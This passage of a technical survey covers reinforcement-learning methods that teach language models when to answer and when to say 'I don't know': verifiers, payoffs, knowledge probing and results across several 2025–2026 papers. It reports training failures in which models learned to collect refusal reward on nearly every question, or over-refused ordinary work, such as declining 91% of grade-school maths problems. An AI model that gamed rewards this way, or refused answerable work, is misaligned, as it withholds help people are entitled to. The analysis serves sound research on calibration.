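Answers to factual questions are names, dates and short phrases, so a verifier can't compare them using algebra. To test how much the choice of verifier matters for such questions, Wei and colleagues trained the same model twice, once with a simple rule-based verifier and once with a language model as the judge. The reward was +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With the judging model, truthfulness (the share right minus the share wrong) reached 37.2, with 19.4% of answers wrong. With the rule-based verifier, truthfulness was −3.6, with 3.6% wrong. The model trained with the rule-based verifier must therefore have got nothing right and abstained on about 96% of questions, although it had answered nearly half of them correctly before this training.

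This reward makes answering worthwhile only if the verifier accepts the answer more than half the time. If it rejects most right answers because of their wording, abstaining is better even on questions the model knows. Exact matching does less harm under more forgiving rewards, such as Wang and colleagues', which make answering better than refusing if the answer has more than a one-in-ten chance of matching. The accuracy of one of their models, MiMo-7B, rose from 36.5% to at least 43% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The models and questions differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

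Wei and colleagues say the judging model captures partial correctness, but the instructions they print for it allow only a score of 1 or 0. If the reference is a set of items, the answer must contain exactly those items. Numbers must match almost exactly, and an answer that contradicts itself gets 0. A model that correctly names three of four band members therefore receives the same −1 as one that invents all four, and would have scored higher by abstaining.

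The judge accepts answers that are worded differently from the reference. One question asks how many times Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The reference states that she has never won it but has had two nominations. The model answered 0, and the judge accepted this. However, the model's reasoning was that none of the retrieved documents mentioned a win. Someone with only that evidence might honestly have said "I don't know", but the judge only compares the model's answer with the reference.

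Wei and colleagues also scored their finished models with three different judges. The trained model's truthfulness score ranged from 35.6 to 39.7 across the judges, while the nearest alternative scored between 14.9 and 18.0.

### Recognising an abstention

The simplest way to detect an abstention is to require the model to write one set phrase in one place. Wei and colleagues and *Abstain-R1* both use "I don't know" inside the answer box. *REIN* (2026) accepts any of a fixed set of such phrases, but only between the answer tags. This restriction matters because a model may write "I don't know" while reasoning and then work out the answer.

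A verifier can easily check for a fixed phrase, but it marks any other way of declining as a wrong answer. A judging model can recognise free-form refusals, as the one in Kirichenko and colleagues' study did, but it makes some errors. With either method, it is still unclear how to treat a hedged reply such as "probably 1912, but I'm not certain". Requiring the model to put its answer in a box removes this ambiguity, because whatever is in the box counts as its answer.

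Wei and colleagues' prompt also provides the reply "invalid question" for questions with a false premise. A model can then distinguish questions that nobody could answer from ones that it can't answer itself. Developers have to make the same distinction in the training data, because they collect the two kinds of question in different ways.

### Questions that have no answer

Whether a question has an answer doesn't depend on the model, so developers can label questions as answerable or unanswerable once and use them to train any model. One way to make unanswerable questions is to alter answerable ones, as Song, Shi and Zhao did with competition problems in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. Each altered question covers the same topic as the original in much the same words, so the model can't tell them apart by subject or style. Wang and colleagues reused that collection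 so that a quarter of their mathematics problems were unanswerable.

Another method is to collect questions that people have asked. According to *Abstain-R1*, the SelfAware dataset contains 1,032 questions that three annotators all judged unanswerable, selected from 2,858 candidates found on question-and-answer websites. It also contains 2,337 answerable questions, chosen because they are similar in meaning to the unanswerable ones. Requiring a unanimous vote makes the labels reliable but removes borderline cases, where deciding whether to abstain is hardest.

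### Questions this model cannot answer

A stranger's birthday has a definite answer, but a model may not know it. Here the right label depends on the model, so developers have to test what it knows, a procedure called knowledge probing. *TIAR* (2026) traces the approach to R-Tuning, a method from 2024. Wei and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They sample 256 responses to each training question, with settings that favour the more probable tokens (a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9).
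2. They check every response against the reference answer.
3. If none is right, they mark the question as outside the model's knowledge.
4. They replace its reference answer with "I don't know".

This is a lenient test of knowledge. If the model answers a question correctly once in a hundred attempts, it has a 92% chance of getting at least one right answer in 256, and the question would then count as known. Even a model that guessed a birthday at random 256 times would have about a 50% chance of being right at least once. *REIN* uses 16 samples, so the one-in-a-hundred question would count as known only 15% of the time. *REIN* therefore describes the boundary as an estimate that depends on the policy, the number of samples and the sampling settings.

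*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) examined how often questions are labeled "known" because of lucky guesses. It used eight attempts per question and counted a question as known if at least one was right. Known questions had five right answers out of eight on average, and about a third had all eight right, so most of the labels reflected real knowledge. The result is less reassuring when 256 samples are used, because a question can then count as known even if the model is right far less often. It doesn't apply to multiple choice, since 16 blind guesses among four options include a right one 99% of the time.

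The most direct use of the labels is supervised training, in which the model imitates the relabelled answers. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) warns that such training can make a model decline too often or leave it still hallucinating. For example, after Wei and colleagues used their version of R-Tuning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions, it declined 91% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy there fell from 83% to 2%.

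### When the labels go stale

Wei and colleagues also tried using the labels in the reward. On questions marked as unknown, an abstention received +1 and anything else −1. On the rest, the rewards stayed at +1, 0 and −1. Average truthfulness over four sets of factual questions fell from 25.6 to 23.2. The share of wrong answers hardly changed (18.8% without the labels and 18.9% with them), but the model abstained more and its accuracy fell from 44.4% to 42.1%.

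Their explanation is that the labels describe the model before training and don't change as it learns. If the model learns the answer to a question marked as unknown, it still gets −1 for giving that answer and +1 for claiming ignorance. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the labels also raise the reward for abstaining on unknown questions from 0 to 1. That alone could cause over-abstention if the model can't tell those questions from the others. Adding the labels to a binary reward raised truthfulness from 4.5 to 11.7, so even outdated labels help if abstaining would otherwise never be rewarded.

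In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid fixed labels by using each GRPO group to decide whether the model knows the answer. If any rollout in the group is right, the question counts as known, and wrong answers and abstentions both receive −1. If none is right, abstentions receive +1 and wrong answers −1. On NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, their Llama model got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, while their reproduction of Wei and colleagues' unlabelled reward got 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong. The difference between right and wrong is modestly higher for KARL, at 26.0 points against 23.4, and some of that gain may come from an initial training stage that mixes in a binary reward.

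Judging from a single group keeps the labels current but makes them noisier. A question that the model gets right one time in five yields no right answer in about 17% of groups of eight rollouts. Abstentions make this worse, because if six of the eight rollouts abstain, only two are left that could show that the model knows the answer.

### Abstain-R1

*Abstain-R1*, by Zhai, Liang and Kang, requires the model to do more than refuse when a question has no answer. One example question defines a positive number x by cos(arctan(x)) = x and asks for x² + y. A good response declines to answer and points out that the question never defines y.

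The developers started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, and first trained it on 4,600 worked examples written by the much larger DeepSeek-V3. They then ran GRPO for 100 steps on Song, Shi and Zhao's competition problems, about 30% of them unanswerable, with five rollouts per question. The reward depends on the kind of question:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
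|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the missing information correctly named | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" alone, or with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

Correct formatting earns a further 1 in every case. The −1 is a response to early runs, in which the model learned to collect the refusal reward on every question and its refusal rate rose to nearly 100%.

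Suppose the model would solve a problem half the time if the problem were sound. If it can explain the defect correctly, abstaining has the higher expected reward when it thinks the problem is more than 60% likely to be defective. If its explanation would be wrong, that threshold rises to about 83%. On a sound problem that is too hard for the model, a wrong guess gets 0 and an honest "I don't know" gets −1. The reward therefore teaches the model to spot defective questions but penalises it for admitting ignorance.

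A 3-billion-parameter judging model compares each explanation with a reference. It is stricter than OpenAI's o4-mini, which the developers used for the final evaluation. In a sample of 174 explanations, the judging model rejected 94 that o4-mini accepted and accepted only 2 that o4-mini rejected. The next table gives results, in percent, on the developers' own test of about 2,900 questions.

| Model | Right, answerable | Refused, answerable | Refused, unanswerable | Refused and explained, unanswerable |
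|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Starting model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| Worked examples only, no GRPO | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| GRPO only, no worked examples | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| No reward for explanations | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| No penalty for refusing answerable questions | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
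| Full Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

The full model refuses more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, which refuses 52.2%, but DeepSeek-R1 is far more accurate on answerable ones (78.6%). *Abstain-R1* concludes that its training preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true relative to the starting model. However, the version trained without unanswerable questions is ten points more accurate on answerable ones, so learning to abstain reduced the accuracy gain from training by more than half.

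Rewarding explanations accounts for only about five points of the 55.1% in the last column. Putting five examples in the prompt, without any training, produces most of the improvement over the starting model, but the fully trained model is better on every measure in the table.

The test questions come from the same collections as the worked examples, so results on other questions are more informative. On Abstain-QA, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, mostly because of the part that asks about well-known and obscure people and things. In the part on South Indian classical music, the model refused 45.5% of unanswerable questions and 38.9% of answerable ones, so it could barely tell them apart.

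### Why some models need examples first

GRPO can only reinforce what the model already samples, so raising the reward for abstaining changes nothing if no rollout contains "I don't know". Developers therefore often begin with a warm-up, or cold start, which is supervised training on examples of the desired behaviour. Once the model sometimes abstains, reinforcement learning can adjust when it does so.

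*Abstain-R1* directly tests whether a warm-up on worked examples is necessary. The starting model refused 9.4% of unanswerable questions, so about 39% of groups of five would contain at least one refusal. That is enough to learn from, and GRPO without worked examples raised refusals to 65.1%. But the starting model gave a correct explanation only 0.6% of the time, so about 3% of groups would contain one, and the strict judge rejected many of those. Without worked examples, correct explanations reached only 8.5%. A warm-up is therefore necessary for behaviour that the model almost never produces, and whether that includes abstaining depends on the model.

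The worked examples need an even mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. *Abstain-R1* used roughly equal numbers so that the model wouldn't start reinforcement learning with a bias towards answering or refusing. Training the model to imitate worked examples for the reinforcement learning questions too, instead of using GRPO, raised refusals of unanswerable questions to 78.4% but lowered accuracy on answerable ones to 47.1%.

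An instruction in the prompt can replace a warm-up. Wei and colleagues used no worked examples. Their prompt tells the model to answer "I don't know" when uncertain, and the Llama model did so on about 8% of questions before training. Wang and colleagues also started directly with reinforcement learning, and the share of unanswerable mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B refused rose from 5.5% to over 74%.

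A model trained this way may come to depend on the instruction. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues included it in only half of the training prompts, and the model's score on unanswerable questions fell to zero when they tested it without the instruction. They conclude that the ability to refuse is tied to the instruction, and recommend that developers keep one in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question.

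## Setting the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstention

Once a verifier can tell right answers, wrong answers and abstentions apart, the designer must choose a reward for each. These three rewards determine how likely the model must be to answer correctly before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

### The threshold

If the model's answer is right with probability q, answering earns q × r_right + (1 − q) × r_wrong on average, while abstaining always earns r_abstain. The two are equal when q is at the abstention threshold:

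t* = (r_abstain − r_wrong) / (r_right − r_wrong)

Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right is above a threshold, t*. Under a binary reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, t* is 0. In the standard form, which gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, t* is λ/(1+λ).

C. K. Chow set out this rule for pattern recognition in 1970. A system minimises its expected loss by rejecting an input when its best guess is too unlikely to be right. The cut-off probability depends only on the penalties for errors and rejections.

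| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Threshold t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.25 |
| +1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
| +1 | +0.5 | −1 | 0.75 |
| +1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| +1 | 0 | −9 | 0.90 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 has the same effect on the threshold as raising the abstention payoff from 0 to 0.5. Under GRPO, the two changes are fully equivalent, because adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the normalised advantages unchanged. Experiments that vary the penalty therefore test the same thing as experiments that vary the abstention payoff. This no longer holds if the reward has another component, such as a formatting bonus.

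### Three payoffs in a group of eight

Suppose the rewards are +1, 0 and −1, and a model has eight rollouts on each of two questions, one hard and one easy. It abstains in two of the eight rollouts for each question.

| Group | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if abstaining | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstaining | −0.25 | 0.83 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
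| Easy: 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstaining | +0.50 | 0.71 | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

An abstention earns 0 in both groups, but training makes it more likely on the hard question and less likely on the easy one. With these payoffs, its advantage is positive whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. With any others, the share of attempts that are right must be below t*. A right answer still has the largest advantage in both groups, but the threshold matters because the model can only choose whether to answer, not whether it will be right.

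Wei and colleagues observed this during training. The share of abstentions rose in groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups containing an abstention and at least one right answer. They describe abstention as penalised in all groups of the second kind, but this isn't quite accurate, because the hard group above contains two right answers and still encourages abstention.

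Normalisation also makes the size of the payoffs matter less than the formula for t* suggests. In a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention has an advantage of +2.65 whether its payoff is 0, +0.5 or −0.9, because when a group has only two reward values, normalisation removes the effect of the gap between them. The size matters only in groups that contain all three outcomes. With two rollouts per question, no group could contain all three. An abstention would then have an advantage of +1 beside a wrong answer and −1 beside a right one, so the threshold would be 0.5 for any abstention payoff between the other two. Larger groups reduce this distortion but don't eliminate it. Dr. GRPO avoids it because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With Dr. GRPO, the lone abstention's advantage is 0.875 at a payoff of 0 and only 0.09 at −0.9.

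### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, uses the payoffs +1, 0 and −1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages. The training set has only 656 questions, according to *TIAR*, which reuses it. They tested the models on CRAG and on three sets they hadn't trained on: NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two require the model to combine several facts.

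The comparison methods include prompting without training, R-Tuning (supervised training with unknown questions relabelled "I don't know") and RLKF, which trains on preferences among right answers, refusals and errors. A binary version of the reward gives −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, averaged over the four test sets. Nearly all the remaining responses are abstentions.

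| Method | Llama, no documents | Qwen, no documents | Llama, with documents | Qwen, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1 / 53.1 | 22.7 / 61.4 | 37.7 / 54.1 | 38.6 / 46.5 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 | 9.8 / 11.3 | 40.1 / 48.8 | 37.7 / 35.6 |
| RLKF | 24.9 / 34.7 | 16.5 / 39.1 | 37.0 / 35.4 | 31.3 / 18.7 |
| Binary reward | 36.7 / 63.3 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 47.9 / 50.1 |
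| TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 | 18.6 / 12.9 | 44.4 / 18.8 | 37.6 / 14.6 |

The binary reward produces the most right answers in every column and almost no abstentions. For Llama with documents, switching to the ternary reward lowers right answers by 7.8 points and wrong answers by 28.9 points. The paper's conclusion reports a reduction in wrong answers of up to 40.1 points relative to ordinary supervised training, which had increased wrong answers. The reduction relative to the untrained model is 35.3 points.

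TruthRL does less well without documents. Llama and Qwen both gave fewer right answers than before training, and Qwen's accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. With Qwen, R-Tuning also had higher truthfulness (right minus wrong) than TruthRL on two sets, −0.9 against −1.6 on NaturalQuestions and −0.7 against −1.7 on MuSiQue. Refusing every question would have scored 0, higher than either method. On MuSiQue, TruthRL's score was negative for both models, with or without documents. Llama without documents attempted about 24% of those questions and got only a third of its attempts right, although the payoffs make answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above one half. The threshold it had learned on CRAG evidently didn't transfer fully to harder questions.

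On a subset of CRAG that almost no method could answer, TruthRL declined 84.5% of the questions and got the other 15.5% wrong. Models trained by ordinary supervised learning or with the binary reward got nearly all of them wrong. This subset favours any model that declines often, because attempts to answer its questions usually fail.

A test on comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger, is harder to pass by refusing to answer. TruthRL reduced wrong answers on this test from 39.8% to 16.5%, mostly by making the model better at answering the questions. Right answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%.

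After training on factual questions, Llama's accuracy on the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, while wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and abstentions rose from 0.7% to 2.7%. The method also improved truthfulness on CRAG. The four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters gained between 22 and 32 points, while Qwen2.5-32B, which started much higher, rose from 29.1 to 40.0.

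### Varying the abstention payoff

Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with abstention payoffs of −0.5 and +0.5, and tested it on CRAG with documents.

| Abstention payoff | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

They conclude that a neutral payoff gives the best balance, but the truthfulness score also counts an abstention as 0, which favours that payoff. If an abstention is instead worth +0.5 to the user, the model trained with a +0.5 payoff scores 51.6 and the model trained with the neutral payoff scores 49.2. The best payoff depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in the intended use.

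The changes between runs roughly test the theory. Raising the payoff for abstaining from 0 to +0.5 raises the threshold for answering from 0.50 to 0.75, so it should remove answers with a 50% to 75% chance of being right. Right answers fell by 6.1 points and wrong ones by 3.6, so about 63% of the answers removed were right, which fits well. Raising the payoff from −0.5 to 0 should have removed answers with a 25% to 50% chance of being right, but only 13% of those removed were right. These are separate training runs, so the answers may also differ for other reasons.

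Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, report that TruthRL's coverage barely changes when they retrain it with different abstention payoffs. This conflicts with Wei and colleagues' results, in which coverage varied from about 66% to 85%. Normalisation could explain why coverage sometimes changes so little, because it removes the payoff's effect on groups with only two outcomes, but neither paper tests this.

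Zhang and colleagues also tested whether TruthRL's advantage comes from abstaining on the right questions. They compared it with the untrained model plus an external filter, which withholds answers when the model seems unsure and was set to let through the same share of answers as TruthRL gave. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the untrained model would have got 84.3% wrong, averaged across three models and three sets of factual questions. The figure for the best filter, which checks whether repeated answers agree in meaning, was almost the same, at 84.6%. TruthRL still made fewer errors than the filtered model because training had improved its answers. Training only for accuracy and then filtering gave an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The abstention payoff may therefore not be the main reason for TruthRL's advantage.

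### A payoff that works for one model and not another

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the payoff for abstaining in two smaller models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct. They used MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Right answers earned +1 and wrong answers −1. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

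| Abstention payoff | Threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| +0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The lack of abstentions when abstaining earns −0.5 is consistent with maximizing reward. A blind guess among four options also earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average, so abstaining can never beat guessing.

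Granite's jump from 7% to 78% also makes sense if the model can barely distinguish the questions it answers correctly from those it doesn't. Before training, it was right a little under half the time, so if it treated all questions alike, it should answer all of them at a threshold of 0.375 and none at 0.50. Qwen was right about two-thirds of the time, so the threshold at which it would stop answering is higher. A payoff tuned on one model therefore can't simply be copied to another, even for the same questions.

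Jha and colleagues claim that payoffs between about −0.25 and +0.3 consistently reduce wrong answers on multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy. Granite's results contradict this, because its accuracy fell to 15% at a payoff of 0 and to zero at +0.3. Given the same five options, Qwen gave more wrong answers after training at −0.25 than before. Small differences mean little because the test set has only about 100 questions, so a share near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

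On MATH, where answers are open-ended, reinforcement learning alone raised Granite's accuracy from 46% to 66% but produced no abstentions. Before training, the model abstained on only 0.03% of these questions. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight answers contains an abstention for GRPO to reinforce.

Supervised training before reinforcement learning solved this but reduced accuracy. The researchers first trained Granite on data with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a payoff of −0.5, it got 35% of questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Replacing only the answers to questions Granite had got wrong, as R-Tuning does, gave worse results at the same payoff, with 21% right and 34% wrong. The researchers attribute this to the amount of "I don't know" in the supervised data, which left the model abstaining on about 60%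 of questions before reinforcement learning began.

After the R-Tuning step, abstention on MATH rose sharply with the payoff for abstaining, from 5% at −0.95 to 44% at −0.5 and 81% at −0.25. On MedMCQA, the same procedure left abstention between 4% and 8% for every payoff from −0.5 to +0.1. The payoff is at best an unreliable control over the model's caution, because its effect depends on what the model already does when training starts, although Jha and colleagues describe it as a direct control.

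### Changing the payoff during training

If every error carries the same penalty, Chow's rule gives a single threshold for all questions. The abstention payoff doesn't need to be higher on hard questions, because the model's q is low on them and abstaining already has the higher expected reward. Any reason to adjust the payoff has to come from how training behaves in practice, especially from failures in which a model never learns the threshold and refuses everything.

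*TIAR* argues that a fixed payoff of 0 for abstaining wrongly treats all questions as equally difficult. It proposes a payoff of 1 − 2p instead, where p is the share of right answers in a group of attempts at the question. This is +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed, and −1 if all succeed. However, both payoffs favour abstention exactly when p is below one half, so the new one strengthens the incentive on either side of that threshold without moving it.

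Putting 1 − 2p into the reward would also change the group's mean and standard deviation, and therefore the other rollouts' advantages. In the hard group above, p is one third, so an abstention would earn a reward of +0.33, and a right answer's advantage would fall from +1.51 to +1.35. *TIAR* therefore calculates ordinary advantages first, then adds 1 − 2p only to the advantages of abstentions. An abstention's advantage rises from +0.30 to +0.63 in the hard group and falls from −0.71 to −1.37 in the easy one.

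The measured gains are small. *TIAR* uses abstention F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are warranted. On Llama, the method beat the fixed payoff on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 datasets by this measure, and on 11 of 24 by accuracy. Each setting had only one training run, so results this close to an even split could be chance. The paper claims the best F1 in five of six categories, but its table of one dataset per category doesn't support this for either model. Adding only 0.3 times the adjustment gave worse results than adding none or all of it, which also suggests that chance differences between runs are large.

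KARL, by Gao and colleagues, rewards abstention only if no rollout in the group is right, which changes the threshold for abstaining. Suppose one rollout abstains and the other seven attempt an answer, each with probability q of being right. The abstention receives +1 with probability (1 − q)⁷, an attempt receives +1 with probability q, and both otherwise receive −1. Abstaining therefore has the higher expected reward only when (1 − q)⁷ exceeds q, which happens when q is below about 0.20. The fixed payoffs in Gao and colleagues' comparison put the threshold much higher, at 0.50, so KARL should give more right answers and more wrong ones, as it did for Llama on NaturalQuestions. A fixed abstention payoff of −0.6 would have made a better comparison, because it also puts the threshold at 0.20.

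Smaller groups raise KARL's threshold, to about 0.32 with three other attempts instead of seven. Using groups of four cut Llama's accuracy on NaturalQuestions from 42.7% to 32.2%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to questions that the model knows the answer to but that look unknown in a small sample. The threshold also rises when the model abstains in other attempts. If it abstains in all seven others, abstaining in the eighth receives +1 whether or not the model knows the answer.

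KARL's preliminary stage is meant to keep training out of that state. Half of the questions use a binary reward, so groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions have no effect on training. The other half keep the KARL reward to preserve the model's ability to abstain. Without the binary questions, accuracy ended at 36.0%. With only binary questions in the first stage, abstention disappeared and did not return, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. The method also failed when Gao and colleagues used it to train a model on questions that the model already got right about 90% of the time. The model then abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

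Whether KARL beats the fixed payoff depends on the model and the questions. For Llama on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, right minus wrong answers came to 48.2 points with KARL and 35.0 with the fixed payoff. For Qwen2.5-7B on NaturalQuestions, the result was 2.1 with KARL and 6.8 with the fixed payoff, though the model trained with the fixed payoff abstained on 83% of the questions.

AWA-RL, which Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) present in *To Answer or to Abstain*, is for search agents, models that look up documents over several steps before answering. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the abstention payoff is itself the threshold. The method sets it in three steps:

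1. A version of the model trained without abstention attempts each training question several times, which gives an estimated success rate p, with a minimum of 0.05.
2. The abstention payoff for that question starts at 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1.
3. During training, the payoff falls if the model refuses more often than these estimates predict for the batch, and rises if it refuses less often.

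For a question with p = 0.1, the starting payoff for abstaining is 0.90 at γ = 1 and 0.37 at γ = 0.2. If the model's chance of success stays at p, answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining when p is above 0.50 at γ = 1, and above about 0.25 at γ = 0.2. Like KARL, AWA-RL can therefore gain accuracy partly by making the model less cautious overall.

The third step addresses a failure seen with fixed payoffs, in which the model learns to refuse almost every question. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a search agent from scratch with a fixed abstention payoff of 0.05, it refused 99.9% of questions. At that payoff, answering is worth more than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above 5%, and the same model got 49.3% right when trained with no payoff for abstention. The researchers point out that refusing is far easier than searching. Normalising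 rewards within each group probably contributes too, because when a group contains only failed searches and refusals, a payoff of 0.05 favours refusal as strongly as one of 0.9. With AWA-RL and γ = 0.2, the model trained from scratch refused 24.6% of questions and got 45.9% right.

If the model first learns to search from worked examples, the fixed payoff no longer leads it to refuse every question, and AWA-RL's advantage shrinks. The table compares runs with similar refusal rates, averaged over three sets of multi-step questions.

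| Payoff | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% |

At the lower refusal rate, AWA-RL gives about two points more right answers than the fixed payoff and slightly fewer wrong ones. At the higher rate, the difference between right and wrong answers is almost the same for both, at 27.4 points for AWA-RL and 27.6 for the fixed payoff.

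## Stating the required confidence in the prompt

A fixed penalty trains a single threshold into the model. With λ = 1, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold suits a trivia quiz but is too low for a question about the dose of a drug. A developer who needs both must either train two models or find a way for one model to change its threshold on request.

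Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold t in the prompt. The prompt includes instructions to answer only if the model's confidence is above t, and it lists the scoring as 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. That loss is the penalty λ that makes t the abstention threshold. The table shows the effect on a model that is 80% sure of its answer.

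| Stated t | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 | Abstain |

### Behavioural calibration

A model is *behaviourally calibrated* if, for every stated confidence threshold t, it answers when its chance of being right is above t and declines when it is below. Unlike ordinary calibration, this doesn't require the model to report a probability.

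Nobody can observe a model's chance of being right on a single question, so researchers check averages. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, set two conditions: the model's accuracy must be above t on the questions it answers, and must be below t on the questions it declines, had it answered them. If a model answers 60 questions and declines 40 at t = 0.75, it must get more than 45 of the 60 right, and it must be the case that it would have got fewer than 30 of the 40 right. They also require that wrong answers become rarer as t rises, and that accuracy at t = 0 be no worse than after ordinary RLVR.

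On easy questions, a model can meet the first condition without following the instruction. For example, a model that gets 93% of GSM8K right meets every target up to 0.9 by answering every question. A useful test therefore also has to check whether the model answers fewer questions when t goes up.

### Stating a penalty without training for it

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested whether the instruction is enough by itself. They let 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, answer "I don't know" and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which was 1, 5, 25 or 100. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, no model ever abstained at any penalty, though the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 25, even a 6% error rate gives an average score of −0.56, so declining every question would have scored higher.

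The stated penalty had some effect on harder questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% with no stated penalty and 20.8% with a penalty of 100, which calls for 99% confidence. Even the most accurate model got 74% of these questions right, so every model should have declined at least a quarter of them. On one grade-school problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 noted that the question was ambiguous, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest answer, and then gave a wrong number.

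These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow stated scoring rules better. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when told in the prompt that only right answers counted. However, this shows only that a stated rule can make a model guess more, not that it can make one more cautious.

### A separate model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues' own method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the standard ternary reward and trains a separate copy of the model for each λ. They used Dr. GRPO, which keeps the size of the penalty in the advantages. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on 2,538 of the harder problems in MATH, with 16 samples per problem. (The researchers chose which training checkpoints to report using the same problems, so the figures may be slightly flattering.)

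| λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

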